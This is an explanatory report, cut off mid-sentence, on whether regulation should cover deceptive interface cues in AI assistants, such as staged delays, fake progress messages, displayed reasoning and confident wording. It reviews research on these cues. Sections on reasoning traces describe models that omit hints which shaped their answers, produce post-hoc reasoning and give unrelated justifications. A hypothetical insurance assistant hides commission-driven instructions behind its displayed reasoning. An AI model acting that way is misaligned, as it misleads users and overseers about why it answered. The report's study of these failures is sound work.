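# Should regulation cover deceptive interface cues in AI assistants?

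## What is a deceptive interface cue in an AI assistant?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. An interface cue is anything an assistant displays or outputs, beyond the substance of its answer, from which a user infers how the system produced the answer or how reliable it is. Examples include a pause, a line reading "Searching the web", a panel of reasoning, and a phrase such as "I am certain". Many cues are accurate. A cue is false, and therefore deceptive, if it implies something untrue about the work, reasoning or reliability behind an answer, whatever its designer intended. People consult assistants about health, money and purchases, so a false cue can harm them, and lawmakers have to decide whether existing rules are enough.

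Effort cues, such as the animated dots of a typing indicator or the message "Reading 12 sources", imply that work took place. Deliberation cues, such as a "Thinking" label or a panel of step-by-step reasoning above the answer, imply that the system weighed the question. Certainty cues imply how likely the answer is to be right, either through confident wording ("this is definitely the cause") or through a figure ("95% confident"). The kinds overlap, since a long pause can suggest both effort and thought, but they are worth distinguishing because different facts determine whether each is true. An effort cue is true if the operations it implies ran, a deliberation cue if the reasoning shaped the answer, and a certainty cue if answers worded that way are right as often as the wording implies.

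### How an answer reaches the screen

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most products stream this text, displaying it as the model generates it, so answers seem to type themselves out. OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, a guide for developers, recommends streaming above every other way of shortening the wait, because users can start reading before the answer is complete. The moving text is a side effect of saving time, but it may still give users an impression of effort.

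Latency, the time between a request and the first visible part of the answer, varies widely. Larger models tend to respond more slowly, as do busy servers. Sometimes the wait has nothing to do with the user's question. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report in *Worth the Wait?* (2026) that until October 2026, a flaw in compar:IA, the French government's site for comparing AI models, delayed other visitors' requests whenever one model was slow to answer. At other times, the system is working on the request. Yu and Nathan explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (2026) that when a programmer asks OpenAI's coding assistant Codex to fix a bug, the system looks for the relevant files, reads them, makes edits and runs tests, which can take minutes.

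The wait can also nearly disappear when somebody repeats a question and the operator returns an answer from a cache, a store of earlier answers. compar:IA began using a cache in March 2026 to cut its costs. Chen and colleagues found that the median stored answer arrived in full within 0.3 seconds, while the median fresh answer to the same set of prompts took 4.3 seconds, and a quarter of the fresh ones took more than 20. The site's programmers had meant the stored answers to look fresh. Their code splits the stored text into about fifteen pieces and releases them with small delays "to mimic real streaming behavior", but a fault elsewhere in the software shortened those delays.

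Many current models also generate a long intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. It can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, and developers can set how much reasoning the model does, though more reasoning takes longer and costs more. The extra computation improves answers to hard questions, so the model is doing work in the ordinary sense during that time.

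Users rarely see the trace itself. OpenAI hides it and offers developers a summary. Google returns an encrypted record with an optional summary, as Google's *Gemini thinking* describes. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw trace, that a different model writes the summary, and that the newest Claude models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), a note on the company's downloadable models, warns that a raw trace may contain harmful material or reveal the operator's private instructions, and recommends using a summarizer model to filter the text first.

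A panel headed "Thinking" often contains one model's rewrite of another model's notes. In a sample from OpenAI's documentation, a developer asks for the capital of France and gets a one-sentence answer. The summary describes the model considering whether to add a hint of Paris's charm, then deciding to reply directly.

### The same display, true or false

Users can't tell from a pause alone whether an AI assistant is still computing or its designer has added a delay. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) added the delay themselves. Their server requested an answer from GPT-4o and released it only after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, while a cursor pulsed on the screen. A model doing extended reasoning can also take 20 seconds. The longer delays in the study changed what people thought of the answers. In the researchers' view,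 a delay from genuine computation may need little justification, but users should get an explanation or some control when a designer sets the pace to influence how they read an answer. They call the deceptive version "performative deliberation", a term they borrowed.

A pause with no message is ambiguous, since one user may take it for thought and another for a bad connection. A message such as "Searching flights" is more specific. It is true if the system is querying flight databases and false if a script prints the phrase for four seconds and does nothing else. OpenAI advises developers to show as much real progress as they can, but concedes that the effect of displaying steps and loading spinners is mostly psychological. Some of Anthropic's models write short updates between operations, such as naming the file they are about to edit. Fake progress displays predate chatbots. Technology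 writer Mike Elgan recalls in *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"* (2026) that people-finder websites run long, fabricated progress bars so that visitors will feel the report is worth paying for. A message can also exaggerate real work, as when the system did search, but much less than the message implies.

Displayed reasoning is harder to classify as deceptive or not, because its accuracy can vary from one question to the next. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers (probes) to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning trace. They compared the probes with a second model that could read only the text so far. On questions that mostly call for recall, the probes could often predict the final answer near the start, well before the text revealed it, while the trace continued as if the answer were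 still undecided. For DeepSeek-R1, the probes and the text-only model improved at about the same rate on graduate-level science questions, with a gap of 0.012 between their rates of improvement, compared with 0.417 on the recall questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.227 and 0.435.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model's answer is settled before the reasoning trace begins. A successful probe proves only that the answer was predictable, so the rest of the trace may still have had some effect. Even so, an interface panel that shows the trace under the same label every time can be accurate for a physics problem and misleading for a trivia question.

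Outsiders have trouble telling whether an assistant is showing text as the model generates it or replaying a finished response. Kereopa-Yorke (2025), in *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability*, concluded from a visual study of several assistants that typing animations start only after the system has generated the whole response. But the developers' documentation describes sending text as the model generates it, and Chen and colleagues treat this as the default for nearly every chatbot answer. Kereopa-Yorke's conclusion is probably wrong for most products, but the error is understandable because a stored answer replayed at the right speed would look identical to a fresh one.

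### Mistakes, friendliness and posing as a person

The accuracy of an interface cue is separate from the quality of the assistant's answer. If an assistant compares 214 insurance plans and recommends a bad one, the message "Comparing 214 plans" is still true. An assistant can also give a good recommendation after showing an invented progress message. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction for reasoning traces. A trace is faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and a faithful trace can still be incorrect.

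Certainty cues are harder to classify. One wrong answer under the words "I am certain" is little evidence that the cue is false, just as one wet afternoon does not refute a forecaster who put the chance of rain at 10%. The test is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, and measuring it takes a record of many answers. A cue that fails this test is false even if the company never measured calibration, though the company may have made an honest mistake and deserve less blame.

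Friendliness mostly falls outside the definition. "Happy to help!" implies nothing about the work behind an answer, even if it makes the user more trusting. But a friendly display can also contain a claim about that work. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, showed some users a "thinking" pane for five seconds before a chatbot's advice. One version of the pane mentioned a safe and supportive environment, which conveys little beyond tone. Another included an aim to rely on evidence-based strategies and psychological studies. The same prompting produced the advice in every group, including the group that saw no pane. The second version therefore looks like a false cue, since it described a way of working that made no difference to the advice.

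Posing as a human is a separate deception, because a user can know that the adviser is software and still believe that it compared 214 plans. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, makes the general point that manipulative design works on people who are fully aware they are talking to a machine. A notice reading "You are chatting with an AI" would correct none of the cues described so far. The two kinds of deception can overlap when a chatbot presents itself as a professional, since the title is a pretense about identity and the confident tone is a certainty cue. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) has a category called "Simulated Authority", in which the system adopts the tone of a doctor or lawyer without the expertise, and users mistake confidence for credibility.

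### An invented example: the insurance assistant

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant which insurance plan to buy, and the assistant recommends one. The assistant's maker earns a commission on that plan.

| What the user sees | What happened | Kind of cue |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of nine seconds | The system retrieved a stored recommendation in 0.3 seconds and then held it back | Effort |
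| The words "Comparing 214 plans" | The system checked 6 plans | Effort |
| Reasoning that leads up to the recommendation | The system generated the reasoning after the choice | Deliberation |
| The words "I am certain" | Such answers are right 70% of the time | Certainty |

The two durations are realistic. Nine seconds is the middle delay in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, and 0.3 seconds is the median for a stored answer on compar:IA. None of the four cues misstates anything about the plan. Its price and cover may be as described, and it might suit the user. The commission gives the maker a motive for the false cues and means they appear right beside a purchase. It is not itself a cue, because an assistant whose maker earned nothing could show the same screen.

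Small wording changes would make most of these cues accurate. The progress message could read "Checked 6 plans". The reasoning could appear under the heading "Why this plan", which would present it as a justification for the choice rather than the process that produced it. "I am certain" could become "answers like this are right about 70% of the time". The pause is harder to fix because it has no wording to change.

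### Dark patterns and two kinds of law

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make. 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots* mentions two familiar examples, the pre-checked box and the subscription that is hard to cancel. Someone has to decide to pre-check a box on a website, but Joshi and colleagues point out that a chatbot's dark patterns may come from its training without anyone having planned them. They add that differences between products suggest design choices matter too. They also note that legal definitions are narrower than those used in design research. The legal definitions focus on practices that induce people to give up something of value, such as money or data, while design research also counts psychological harms that build up slowly and may fall outside consumer law.

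Two bodies of law could apply to the insurance assistant. Consumer law covers businesses that deal with the public, whatever technology they use, and broadly prohibits misleading or unfair practices, though the exact tests differ between the United States and Europe. AI-specific law imposes duties based on the technology. In Virginia, for example, the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends reintroducing chatbot legislation that would target design features rather than content and make transparency mandatory. Consumer law can apply to "Comparing 214 plans", but usually only after somebody has shown that the message was likely to mislead. A chatbot statute could prohibit such a message in advance, but would not cover the same false progress bar on an ordinary price-comparison site.

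## Do delays and visible work make answers seem better?

Delays and visible work sometimes make answers seem better. People tend to value a service more when they can watch it work, and they rate a chatbot's answers as slightly more thoughtful after a pause of several seconds. But seeing the work improves their opinion more than waiting does, and long waits put people off. Most of the experiments used simulated websites or assigned tasks, and the participants weren't buying anything.

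### The labor illusion

*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) is named for its finding that people value a service more when they see it working, even if the result is the same. Its five experiments used imitation travel and dating sites. In the first, 266 people searched for the same flight. Some got results at once. The rest waited 10 to 60 seconds in front of a progress bar, and half of these also saw a changing list of the sites being searched, with fares appearing as they were "found". Everyone got the same itineraries and prices. On a seven-point scale of perceived value, which combined questions about quality, willingness to pay and similar matters, people who saw the list averaged 5.36, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Scores generally fell as the wait grew, with or without the list.

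In the next experiment, 118 people tried two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site showed its list, 62% chose it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% chose it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

The amount of work mattered much less than the display. In one experiment, everybody waited 30 seconds, but the site reported searching 3 airfare sites for some people and 36 for others. Participants noticed the difference, but it had no detectable effect on how much they valued the service. Showing the moving list raised the average value rating from 4.46 to 4.89. In another experiment, some people saw a list of about 100 sites before the search began and then waited with only a progress bar. They valued the service less than people who watched the live list did, even though they thought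 it had searched more sites (about 53, compared with 28). Buell and Norton argue that people feel grateful when they watch the effort, but not when they simply know about it.

The evidence on this point is weaker than the headline suggests. When the site searched only three places, its score was about 0.2 points higher with the list, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had 116 people in four groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit from real work.

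Visible effort can also lower ratings. On the dating site, participants received a "perfect match" whose photograph was attractive, average or unattractive. With an unattractive photograph, the service scored 3.24 when the match appeared instantly, 3.23 after 15 seconds with a plain bar, and 2.47 after 15 seconds of visible searching. People seem to think worse of a service when they see it put in effort and still produce a poor result.

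These sites showed animated lists without searching for anything, so the participants were responding to false cues of effort. Buell and Norton see no ethical problem in showing customers real operations, but write that inducing an illusion of labor "moves closer to an ethical boundary".

### A pause before a chatbot's answer

Tan and colleagues tested whether a bare delay has a similar effect when the service is a language model. Their 240 participants were American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Half did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan, and half did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. Each person completed three tasks, with the same delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer. The text then streamed at 25 tokens a second for everyone. The researchers left out any "thinking" label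 to learn what people would infer from the delay alone.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9. The paper's abstract describes answers after both longer delays as more useful, but the detailed results show a reliable difference only between 2 and 9 seconds. Delay made no detectable difference to ratings of clarity, relevance or understanding, or to how far participants trusted the information. The trust result counts against the argument that a pause makes people believe an answer.

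Participants sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text whether they waited 2 seconds or 20. The number of prompts varied more by type of task, averaging 6.2 for creation and 5.1 for advice.

About 27% of participants said they noticed a delay when the wait was 2 seconds, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20. When the researchers asked the 140 people who noticed a delay how it had affected them, 63 described little or no effect. Forty-three, or 18% of the whole sample, took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others doubted the system, especially after the longest waits, and one wondered whether the internet connection had failed.

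Participants wrote their own prompts and GPT-4o generated a new answer each time, so WSN (2026), New York University's student newspaper, was wrong to report that the answers were identical in every group. Because the researchers assigned the delays at random, the answers should have been equally good on average, but the study did not compare ratings of the same text.

Tan and colleagues recommend calibrating speed instead of always minimizing it. They suggest that makers of writing assistants and similar tools might delay finished answers by an amount suited to the task, and argue that a pause can give users time to reflect. They concede that novices may be more inclined than experts to overtrust a slow answer, and that even a small artificial wait could be dangerous in health care or finance. Lead author Felicia Tan told WSN that a designer who wanted a model to appear more powerful than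 it is "could just make it slow".

Elgan accuses the researchers of wanting to trick users. That is a little unfair, since they call for transparency about deliberate pacing. But the advice to slow down a fast model is in some tension with that call, because users who learn that the pause is artificial may stop taking it as a sign of thought.

### The same words, streamed or instant

Chen and colleagues compared identical texts delivered at different speeds on compar:IA, a site that shows each visitor two anonymous models' answers to one prompt and invites a vote. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either streamed a new answer or showed a stored one from that model almost immediately. The site's designers had expected that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable.

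Voters preferred the streamed answers by a wide margin. Among answers to the same prompt, instant replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4), counting only votes that picked a winner. When a replay competed directly with a fresh answer, it won 22% of the time.

Stored answers might have been worse, for instance because they were out of date. To check, Chen and colleagues looked at 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. The same text won 57% of those votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Unlike the random draw, this comparison doesn't protect against other differences between visitors, but it rules out differences in wording.

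Voters could also attach labels to their choices. They were 21 points less likely to call a replayed answer complete, 13 points more likely to call it superficial and 8 points more likely to call it incorrect. They were blaming the content for a difference in delivery. The labels were optional and came with the vote, so voters may have used them to justify a choice they had already made rather than to report what they believed about accuracy.

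Part of the penalty came from contrast, because an instant answer usually appeared beside one that was still being written out. Visitors could give each answer a thumbs-up, and they did so for 5.6% of answers when both were fresh. The rate for replays, which appeared instantly, was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower beside another replay. Instant answers therefore did worse even when both appeared at once.

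The main result is based on 1,005 decisive votes, and the prompts were unusual. Only repeated questions could trigger a replay, and the ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the eligible answers. Many prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, or exercises that several visitors had copied word for word. A person asking about a complicated insurance claim might react differently.

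It's also unclear why streaming helps. Visitors may have inferred that the model was working harder, as the labor illusion would predict, or found the text easier to follow when it arrived gradually. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these explanations by telling half the readers that software sets the pace independently of the model's work. The answer matters for regulation because, if the benefit comes from easier reading, pacing a stored answer is closer to choosing a legible font than to faking effort.

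### Why longer waits can hurt

Chen and colleagues also studied slow answers. Simply comparing slow answers with fast ones is misleading because hard questions take longer and draw longer answers. The researchers therefore used congestion to isolate delays unrelated to what a given visitor had asked, measuring how slow each model was for other visitors on the same day, relative to the length of its answers.

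Among streamed answers, slower ones were not detectably more likely to win. The researchers estimate that doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between -5.4 and +1.4 points. Doubling the wait did reduce the chance that a visitor asked a second question, by about 1.3 points from a base of 23%. Most of that drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were about a minute or more.

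The team found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a free service whose users agreed to have their conversations collected. Slower replies made users less likely to send another message, although the congestion-based estimate was clear only for the older GPT-3.5 models, not for the GPT-4 class. Stopping is an imperfect measure of dissatisfaction because some people stop when they have their answer. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) asked people directly and found that delays reduced their trust and willingness to continue. Most said they would use the fastest system.

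Slowness can even make a machine seem less accurate. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In a typical one, participants read that a statistical algorithm or a human colleague had made a prediction "immediately" or "after a long pause". They judged slow predictions more accurate than fast ones when they came from the human, but less accurate when they came from the algorithm.

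How hard people think the task is seems to explain this. In one study, 81% said that predicting sales was difficult for a human, while 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. Participants thought that slow algorithms had exerted more effort, but they gave no credit for effort on an easy task. The researchers then told people that some predictions were very difficult because only one or two pieces of information were available. People judged those predictions more accurate when they came slowly, and the pattern was similar for humans and algorithms.

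In the last study, two hundred people chose football predictions from an algorithm and earned a small bonus for each one that came true. Predictions labeled as fast made up 63.5% of their picks. Efendić and colleagues' participants read about response times rather than waiting, and the algorithm was a forecasting tool, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that writes in sentences.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because each involved a different change in timing. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and then let the answer appear gradually as usual. They found no further gain in how thoughtful answers seemed between 9 and 20 seconds. The instant replays on compar:IA showed the whole answer at once. Congestion lengthened the total time to the last word, for answers that already took a median of 20 seconds. A short pause may therefore help a very fast answer, while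 more time may add little to a slow one. The task probably matters too. Users may accept that a machine needs time to give advice about a career change, but not to do a calculation. That would fit Efendić and colleagues' results, but Tan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of delay differed between creation and advice tasks. Neither team tested a chatbot on a task that people consider easy for a machine.

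### What a company could gain

A company whose assistant can answer instantly has some incentive to hide its speed. The insurance assistant that retrieves a stored recommendation in 0.3 seconds might look careless if it displayed the result at once. Holding the answer back for nine seconds could make it seem more thoughtful, and showing an animated list of plans would probably have a larger effect. Both cost the company less than searching more plans.

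Companies have less reason to inflate the numbers. In Buell and Norton's experiment, people did not clearly value a search of 36 sites more than a search of 3. "Comparing 6 plans", shown with the same animation, might therefore impress users almost as much as the false "Comparing 214 plans". If so, a rule against exaggerated counts would do very little harm to honest companies.

Companies also have reasons not to add delay. Chen and colleagues conclude that their results do not support slowing answers to make them seem more thoughtful, because users leave. A staged search may make a bad recommendation look worse, as it did on the dating site. Buell and Norton also warn that customers who suspect manipulation stop being impressed by effort, though this deters a company only if its customers are likely to discover the manipulation.

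These experiments do not show that staged effort increases sales, although a false search message could plausibly push someone toward a particular insurance plan. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured purchases or tested a commercial deception. The streamed answers on compar:IA were accurate cues, since visitors were watching the model write. The study measured the votes lost when a stored answer appeared instantly, but nobody has yet tested whether replaying it slowly would win them back. Buell and Norton came closer to measuring purchases by asking about willingness to pay and future use, but these were stated intentions about imaginary websites.

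### Artificial delay in real products

Designers have for years made ordinary software appear to be working harder than it is. The best-known example is TurboTax, an American tax-preparation program. In The Atlantic's *Why Some Apps Use Fake Progress Bars*, Waddell describes an animation in which a virtual tax form lit up line by line while the program appeared to check his return. Waddell and a colleague read the website's source code and, in a passage quoted in The Billfold's *The Progress Bars in TurboTax Are Fake* (2017), found that the animation was fixed and did not seem to communicate with the company's servers once it had started. Every user saw the same animation for the same length of time, according to the excerpt in University of Waterloo's *Is honesty always the best policy in design?*. Waddell was told that the delay assured users the program was working hard, even when the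 result was ready almost instantly.

Eytan Adar, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this sort of design "benevolent deception", a term he coined with two Microsoft researchers in 2013. In the university's *Just wait…trust me* (2017), he explains that the TurboTax delay was meant to build confidence among customers who had just handed over their financial data. Whether it was benevolent depends partly on what customers did with that confidence, since someone reassured by a fake check might not do a real one.

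Game developers have made similar admissions. In PC Gamer's *Devs casually expose far-reaching loading bar conspiracy*, Rami Ismail recalls projects that faked loading bars or extended loading times, and another developer says people don't trust a bar that moves too quickly. The design company Cloud Four describes a more sympathetic case. The length of a setup process was hard to predict, so the team displayed an invented progress bar, and fewer users gave up. Although the bar didn't show how far the work had actually got, the work was under way, whereas the TurboTax animation suggested a check that was not happening at that moment.

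These are mostly anecdotes from people who noticed a fake or built one, and they don't show how common the practice is. Elgan gives no data for his remark about people-finder sites, although those sites would be the closest parallel to an assistant that earns a commission.

There is even less public evidence about AI assistants. The clearest documented case is the imitation of streaming on compar:IA, which had no product to sell. The programmed pauses lasted 0.2 seconds each, about three seconds in total for a longer answer. On October 12, 2026, the programmers merged a fix that lets each answer stream at its own pace, so the imitation should now work as they intended. Chen and colleagues could trace this because compar:IA publishes its source code. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the server code behind a commercial assistant.

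## Do displayed reasoning and confident wording mislead users?

Displayed reasoning and confident wording can both mislead users, though most of the measured effects are modest. People follow an AI system's recommendations more often when they see its reasoning, even if they know it lacks a relevant fact. The displayed reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. Confident wording makes people less likely to report errors in an argument, but it doesn't necessarily make them trust the argument more.

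### A "thinking" pane before advice

In an experiment by Cox and colleagues, a five-second "thinking" pane shown before a chatbot's advice did not affect the advice, but it changed some of the participants' ratings of the chatbot. The 234 American participants each brought two personal problems, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling. About a third saw an emotionally supportive pane, a third saw one conveying expertise, and the rest saw none.

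The supportive pane raised the chatbot's average warmth rating to 4.71 out of 7, from 4.01 without a pane. The expertise pane raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100, but only one of the four statements in that score mentions trust. The other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. Neither pane detectably changed ratings of competence or the desire to use the chatbot again. The paper's introduction describes the expertise pane as making the chatbot seem competent, but only participants' written comments support this.

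Some participants believed what the pane showed. One wrote that the chatbot's information was "based on what it considered reliable sources", although the pane's text came from a separate prompt that asked for a statement of the chatbot's values. Another felt let down because "the effort displayed did not match the outcome", much like the people who watched a dating site search hard and then got a poor match.

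The group without a pane apparently had no five-second wait either, so the pause may explain some of the difference. The wording also had an effect, since participants found the supportive pane more emotionally responsive than the other pane, which lasted just as long.

### Decisions with and without visible reasoning

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) measured decisions as well as agreement. Its 752 participants acted as hiring managers, studying ten past hiring decisions and then judging 40 candidates. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw an AI recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. One group saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" instead of reasoning. The other groups saw either one or three lines of reasoning that led to the recommendation. The researchers adapted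 this text from reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made the recommendations.

For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the remaining 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted more toward the correct answer than either of the other two. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. Even so, participants' final decisions matched the AI's recommendation 81.3% of the time when they saw brief reasoning, 81.7% when they saw longer reasoning, and 77.3% when they saw only the spinner.

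This agreement reduced how much people gained from knowing something the AI didn't. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the spinner group, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with longer reasoning. Part of the gap may reflect higher starting accuracy, because the researchers report that visible reasoning modestly improved decisions when the AI knew as much as the participants. The final decisions of people who saw longer reasoning were therefore not necessarily three points worse. Someone choosing insurance could be in a similar position if she knows about a planned operation and the assistant doesn't.

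The evidence is mixed on whether showing an AI's reasoning leads people to accept wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong, and paid them for correctly judging whether each was right. Participants accepted 60.4% of the right answers when they saw only the answer, and 75.0% when they also saw the reasoning trace. For wrong answers, the figures were 54.2% and 54.0%. They conclude in the abstract that traces increase acceptance regardless of correctness, but these figures show an increase only for right answers. With 25 people in each group, neither finding is firm.

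Participants also rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Those who saw the actual trace found it helpful 56.5% of the time. Another group saw a justification that a different model had written afterwards, which had played no part in producing the answer, and found it helpful 83.0% of the time.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations increase reliance on wrong answers. When the model gave an explanation but no sources, participants answered 78.2% of questions correctly if the model was right and 17.2% if it was wrong. Without the explanation, they did worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong. Explanations also made participants more confident in their answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

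Adding an explanation makes an answer both longer and more detailed, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of length. Chen, Gao and Liang varied the length of the reasoning and detected no difference in agreement between the brief and longer versions. Whether users see any reasoning may matter more than how much they see, just as a visible search mattered more than the number of sites searched.

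Users' preferences are a poor guide to which display helps them catch mistakes. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six reasoning formats with 50 participants. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also mistook correct reasoning for errors more often, and showed high trust but little willingness to check. A company that chooses its display by asking users what they like could therefore unintentionally make errors harder to find.

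### Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

A reasoning trace can be incomplete even if the model generated every word of it before answering. A common test of faithfulness plants a hint in the question and checks whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 downloadable reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint. Suppose it picks B.
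2. Young repeats the question with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option, say C. One hint attributes that answer to an expert professor at Stanford.
3. If the model switches to C, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another model reads the trace and judges whether the reasoning relies openly on the hint.

Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 53.9% when the hint was the professor's opinion and 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

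The rates depend heavily on how researchers score the traces. When Young tried a method that first searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%. The rate for the professor hint rose to 97.3%, presumably because a trace can mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. An earlier paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's main method gave 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a difference he attributes partly to more explicit hints. These percentages are not honesty rates for current products, but every model in Young's test left out an influential hint some of the time.

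The insurance assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose its maker gives the model hidden instructions to favor the plan that pays a commission. The displayed reasoning might compare premiums and cover at length without mentioning those instructions, and a user who read it would be misled about why the model chose that plan. This is an extrapolation, since Young used exam questions rather than commercial instructions.

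A user might learn even less from what the product displays. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. A summary shown in place of the trace could also omit the hint.

Reasoning traces can affect a model's answers, however. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the traces of three models as if the models had generated them. One was an instruction to leave Einstein off a list of the century's greatest scientists. Across 50 such requests, DeepSeek-R1 normally included the expected name 99.7% of the time, but only 26.4% of the time after an insertion with an extreme rationale, such as hatred of humans.

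Asking for an explanation afterwards was much less informative. When the researchers asked why the name was missing, DeepSeek-R1's replies acknowledged the extreme rationale 5.1% of the time and a milder one 35.3% of the time. The other replies gave unrelated reasons, such as covering a range of fields. A user who asks an assistant to justify its recommendation may therefore get a plausible answer but learn little about how the system chose what to recommend.

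*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine downloadable models and found that their traces, too, often continued after the answer was settled. By stopping the reasoning once their probe predicted the answer with high confidence, Boppana and colleagues could cut the generated text by up to 80% on recall questions, with similar accuracy, and by up to 30% on graduate-level science questions. But passages in which a model backtracked or reconsidered appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed large shifts, so a phrase like "Wait, let me check that" is often a sign of real uncertainty.

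*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This gives less assurance to users who want only a simple recommendation, since the model may not need the reasoning to produce one.

### Calibration and current models

The test for certainty cues is calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches accuracy. An assistant that labels 100 answers "90% confident" is calibrated if 90 are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if 70 are right. A calibrated label can still be unhelpful. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is calibrated, but its label doesn't help users tell the good answers from the bad ones.

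Models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested question-answering systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence on almost every question but was right about 82% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its accuracy when the evidence was clean and mildly too high when the evidence was buried. Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

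*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not always better calibrated, although larger models and more reasoning generally help. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst. Two models beat the human tester. Opus was slightly too cautious, with stated confidence below its accuracy on all four types of question.

Confidence figures can also help rank a model's answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry problems and estimate its chance of resolving each one. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the rest. Given one problem it resolved and one it did not, there was about a 71% chance that it had assigned the higher probability to the one it resolved, compared with 50% for guessing.

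*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. This is a useful warning against treating "95% confident" as a measurement, but the claim is too broad, because some models' stated confidence does track their accuracy.

In these tests, models gave their confidence as numbers, but users in ordinary conversations mostly see words. Phrases like "clearly" and "I am certain" have no agreed percentage, so researchers know less about whether everyday wording matches how often a model is right.

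### Confident and hedged wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the effect of tone on 800 online workers. Each participant saw an image and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI system's moral judgment and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. The researchers altered the rest to omit an important step, introduce a contradiction or add a made-up detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" or "without doubt" in a confident one.

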